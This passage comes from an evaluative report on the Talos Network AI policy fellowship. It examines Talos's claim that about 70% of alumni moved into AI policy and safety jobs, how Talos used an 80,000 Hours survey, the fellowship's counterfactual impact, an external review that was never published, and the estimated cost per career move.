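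## What have alumni gone on to do, and how much of it is due to the fellowship?

Talos Network's main evidence that the fellowship works is a count of career moves. In November 2025, it told donors that 58 of 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70%, had moved into jobs that contribute directly to advanced AI policy and safety. Talos did the count itself, and nobody outside the organisation seems to have repeated it, though an outsider could try using Talos's public alumni page.

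### What the 70% includes

Talos gave examples of qualifying jobs, at the European Commission, the Centre for European Policy Studies, Britain's AI Security Institute and more than a dozen think tanks, but no rule for deciding which jobs qualify. It also describes the jobs in different ways. Later in the same appeal, it says they contribute to "AI safety", without mentioning policy, and in its 2026 advertisement for an incubator lead, it says they "directly shape AI safety policy". Talos names Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, as an alumni employer. A technical researcher there fits the appeal's two descriptions better than the advertisement's.

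Talos did not say when it checked people's jobs, how many of the 58 already worked in the field when they applied, or whether it counted placements as jobs. Counting placements would greatly affect the result only if many of the 83 were still on them, which was probably not the case. Talos had 66 graduates around the start of 2025, so the count adds only 17 people, roughly the size of the spring 2025 cohort. Even if all 17 were on placements and Talos counted them all, 41 of the earlier 66 (62%) would still have moved.

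The newer figure is harder to accept. By September 2026 Talos had 130 alumni and said that "over 70%" of its fellows had moved into relevant roles. Over 70% of 130 is at least 92 people, up from 58 in 2025, so at least 34 of the 47 newest alumni would have had to find such a role. But those 47 probably include the spring 2026 fellows, whose placements ran until October. Most likely, Talos either counted placements or calculated the percentage for an older, smaller group. If it used an older group, the figure may be the 2025 one rounded up, since 58 of 83 is 69.9%.

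Before 2025, the organisation mostly reported placements.

| Date | Fellows so far | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | 12 | Six or seven on placements |
| Late 2023 | About 30 | 13 placed at think tanks, "a significant number" working on AI governance |
| Around the start of 2025 | 66 | "Many" in influential roles |
| November 2025 | 83 counted, over 100 in the alumni network | 58 in relevant jobs |
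| September 2026 | 130 | "Over 70%" in relevant roles |

The figure of about 30 comes from Training for Good's December 2023 job advertisement, *Hiring a CEO and EU Tech Policy Lead*. Charity Entrepreneurship reported the 13 placements and a forecast that Training for Good would move four to eight people into full-time AI governance jobs in Europe during 2023. If that forecast was about right, either most of the 58 moves came later, from bigger cohorts, or Talos now counts more kinds of job.

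### Careers with a public record

The most prominent fellow from the first cohort is almost certainly Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford. Charity Entrepreneurship described an unnamed fellow who had co-founded an AI think tank that works directly with the UN and had written for The Economist with Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry. Reuel was Marcus's co-author. She is also a founding member of the German think tank KIRA, according to Carnegie Council's *Anka Reuel*, and Talos now lists KIRA among the organisations its alumni co-founded.

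In April 2023, Marcus and Reuel argued in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence* that global governance should be a priority because of risks ranging from bias and misinformation to something worse. Marcus later recalled in *A CERN for AI and the global governance* that they had wanted a "global, neutral, non-profit" agency. He thought a proposal that autumn by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others resembled theirs in many ways. Reuel also worked with members of the Centre for the Governance of AI on how to design AI ethics boards. According to *Anka Reuel*, her profile at Harvard's Belfer Center, she has since become a fellow there, and her research includes how to make AI benchmarks valid.

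It is hard to credit much of this to the fellowship. In 2022, Training for Good mentioned a Stanford PhD student, presumably Reuel, as one of the two fellows pursuing other goals. If so, she took the course, spent the week in Brussels and met people there, which may have drawn her into policy. But she was already doing a doctorate at one of the best places in the world to study AI, and she would probably have had an impressive career anyway.

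Several former fellows have staff profiles at the Centre for Future Generations. Zoe Tzifa-Kratira, who arrived in October 2025, is an Advanced AI Researcher and turns technical safety research into policy recommendations (Centre for Future Generations, *Zoe Tzifa-Kratira*). Thomas Van Damme, who arrived with her, is a Foresight Analyst (Centre for Future Generations, *Thomas Van Damme*). Fabio Marinello also came as a Talos fellow and builds scenarios of AI's future with modelling tools from economics (Centre for Future Generations, *Foresight Analyst*). The profiles are undated, so these could be the roles they held on placement or jobs they got afterwards.

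Both of the 2025 arrivals had worked on AI safety before. Tzifa-Kratira had researched how to detect deception by AI models. Van Damme had worked at the Safe AI Forum, where he studied how inspectors examine source code, as a precedent for verifying what AI developers do.

In 2026 the centre's board moved all its work on advanced AI into a new independent foundation, Arq, led by Max Reddel, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*. Talos counts Arq among the organisations its alumni co-founded, though it doesn't name the alumni, and Arq started with an existing programme of work. Reddel, who led the advanced AI team at the centre, is also on Talos's board, as the Centre for Future Generations discloses in *Max Reddel*. Such ties are fairly common in a field this small, but they make a job on Reddel's team weaker evidence of what employers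 think of Talos fellows than a job at an organisation with no ties to Talos.

Kathrin Gardhouse did her placement at The Future Society, where she advised on applying the AI Act to general-purpose models. She then became a summer research fellow in EU law at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI's *Kathrin Gardhouse*). She had already worked as a data protection officer and a consultant on AI governance. She also leads policy at AI Governance and Safety Canada and advises Canada's federal and provincial governments. Francesco Tasin went from Talos's summer fellowship to the European Policy Centre, where he works on cloud infrastructure regulation and AI governance (Tech Policy Press' *Francesco Tasin*). The centre hosts Talos placements, so his post may have begun as one.

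Some of Talos's most impressive claims are the hardest to check. It has said since its 2025 funding proposal that alumni work at the EU AI Office, but it has not named any of them, and no public profile seems to confirm the claim. Even three or four former fellows would be an achievement in an office of about 140 people. Talos also says alumni work at the OECD, but the OECD also hosts fellows on placements, so some of these alumni may not have permanent jobs there.

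Alumni also reportedly co-founded the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a Paris organisation with a team of seven. In his *CV*, CeSIA's director, Segerie (2026), lists contributions to all three drafting rounds of the Code of Practice, which sets out how makers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. He writes that the final draft included some recommendations word for word. Talos has not said which of CeSIA's founders was a fellow.

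### The 80,000 Hours survey

Talos told donors that a survey 80,000 Hours published in September 2025 had "independently validated" its success and ranked it the "#2 source" of AI policy talent in the world, but the survey was about a different subject.

For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, two of the site's staff asked 38 leaders of organisations that work on AI safety about their hiring. One topic was how people can best build their skills to get a job. Several programmes came up more than once, and 80,000 Hours listed them in order:

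1. BlueDot's courses
2. The Talos Fellowship
3. MATS, which mainly trains technical researchers
4. Fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI
5. The ERA fellowship in Cambridge
6. The Pivotal Research Fellowship

The leaders recommended Talos as a way to prepare for a job. They did not rank where their policy staff had come from, and the list mixes policy programmes with technical ones. 80,000 Hours did not publish how often each programme came up, so second place could reflect only a few mentions. It also did not name the 38 leaders, some of whom may host Talos fellows. Talos may have seen a fuller breakdown, but it has not cited one.

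The real result is still good. BlueDot mostly runs online courses, so it does not compete directly with a programme that includes placements. Talos could truthfully have told donors that it came first among the fellowships on the list, ahead of the much better-known Centre for the Governance of AI.

### Would it have happened anyway?

One reader of the November 2025 appeal commented that Talos's list of open questions left out the biggest one, whether fellows "do more to reduce AI x-risk than the counterfactual hire". X-risk, or existential risk, is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, and the counterfactual hire is whoever would have got the job if the fellow had not. Talos does not seem to have replied to the comment.

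Without the fellowship, a placement would often have gone unfilled, since Talos pays the fellow. But for a permanent job, the employer would normally have hired the next-best candidate. The fellowship then adds only the difference between what the fellow and that candidate would achieve in the job, plus whatever good the other candidate does elsewhere.

The strongest reply to the commenter is that the next-best candidate may be much worse or may not exist. The leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey had trouble finding people with policy experience and European citizens who know about AI. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that "the pool of European nationality AI talent is very small". If a fellow fills a post at the AI Office that would otherwise stay unfilled, their whole contribution is additional.

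But if employers are so short of Europeans who understand AI, a capable one should be able to find a job without Talos. The case for crediting Talos is strongest for fellows who knew little about AI policy before they joined, such as an economist who had never considered it. It is weaker for Tzifa-Kratira, Van Damme and Gardhouse, who were already in the field. Three people with public profiles are not a fair sample of 130, and the fellowship may have moved them from research or Canadian policy into European policy, where they were more useful. Still, Talos favours people who take the risks of advanced AI seriously, and many of them would already have been looking for this kind of work.

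*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring in the field, describes the same trade-off. Fellows who are less committed to the mission may be less likely to stay in AI safety, but a programme makes more difference when they do. A high rate of career moves can therefore reflect good training, or the selection of people who would have moved anyway. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, so Talos's 70% is respectable but not unusual. The review is cautious about such rates in general. It also found very little recent public information on what AI governance organisations need, so the scarcity argument rests mostly on surveys and anecdotes.

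It is also hard to judge how much credit Talos deserves, because some alumni worked with other programmes that could count them as successes too. Gardhouse did a fellowship at the Institute for Law & AI after Talos, Van Damme did one with the Future Impact Group beforehand, and Tasin worked with the same group in Oxford.

Conrad wrote in Talos's 2025 funding proposal that many placements turn into full-time jobs for people who might not otherwise have entered the field, but he didn't say how many. Talos could get a decent estimate of the fellowship's effect by following up applicants who reached the last interview and narrowly missed a place. There should be plenty of them, since Talos turns down about 98% of applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, so these applicants are probably much like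 the fellows who narrowly got in. If 60% of them also ended up in AI policy, the fellowship would look far less important than if 20% did.

### The external review

In 2022, Training for Good planned to estimate the value of a fellow's whole career, subtract what the career would have been worth without the programme, and adjust the difference for the charity's share of the credit. For example, if a career is worth 100 units with the fellowship and 60 without it, and the charity deserves half the credit for the difference, its impact is 20 units. Talos today publishes the number of career transitions, which the same plan called a "proxy".

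The charity also planned an external review of all its work, at first for the second half of 2023, and said it would share the review publicly by default. Charity Entrepreneurship then gave a date of October 2023 and a narrower purpose, to estimate the fellowship's counterfactual effect on careers. By then the promise was to share the full review with donors and publish as much of it as possible. In December 2023 Training for Good said the evaluation was under way and it expected to publish the results in early 2024.

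The results do not seem to have been published. Talos did not cite them in its appeals for 2025 and 2026, when it needed new donors and a favourable review would have helped persuade them. Perhaps the evaluators never finished, or the sample was too small to support firm conclusions, since only about 30 people had taken part by then. Open Philanthropy may have seen a private version before it renewed its funding. In any case, a review from 2023 would now cover less than a quarter of the alumni.

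### What one career move costs

Without that review, only a rough calculation is possible. Talos's 2026 budget is about €50,000 per fellow for 50 fellows. If 35 of them (70%) move into relevant jobs, each move costs about €71,000. If half of those 35 would have moved anyway, each move due to the fellowship costs about €143,000.

| Share who would have moved anyway | Cost per additional move |
|---|---|
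| None | €71,000 |
| 25% | €95,000 |
| 50% | €143,000 |
| 75% | €286,000 |
| 90% | €714,000 |

Nobody has measured the share in the left-hand column, and the 50% is only an illustration. The calculation also assumes that the 2026 fellows will do as well as earlier ones and that Talos spends what it planned. It counts the whole budget as spending on the fellowship, although some of it pays for the Policy Leaders Programme, so the true cost per fellow is lower. On the other hand, it leaves out the time that hosts spend supervising fellows. It also counts a junior post at a think tank and a job enforcing the AI Act as equally valuable, and doesn't account for the chance that a fellow took a job that someone just as good would have filled.

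A donor who funds one extra fellow pays less per career move. By Talos's own figures, a junior placement and a place at the Brussels summit cost €21,000 together, which works out at €30,000 per career move, or €60,000 if half of those moves would have happened anyway. These estimates only hold if the existing staff can handle another fellow and the next applicant is as likely to find a job as the fellows Talos already accepts.
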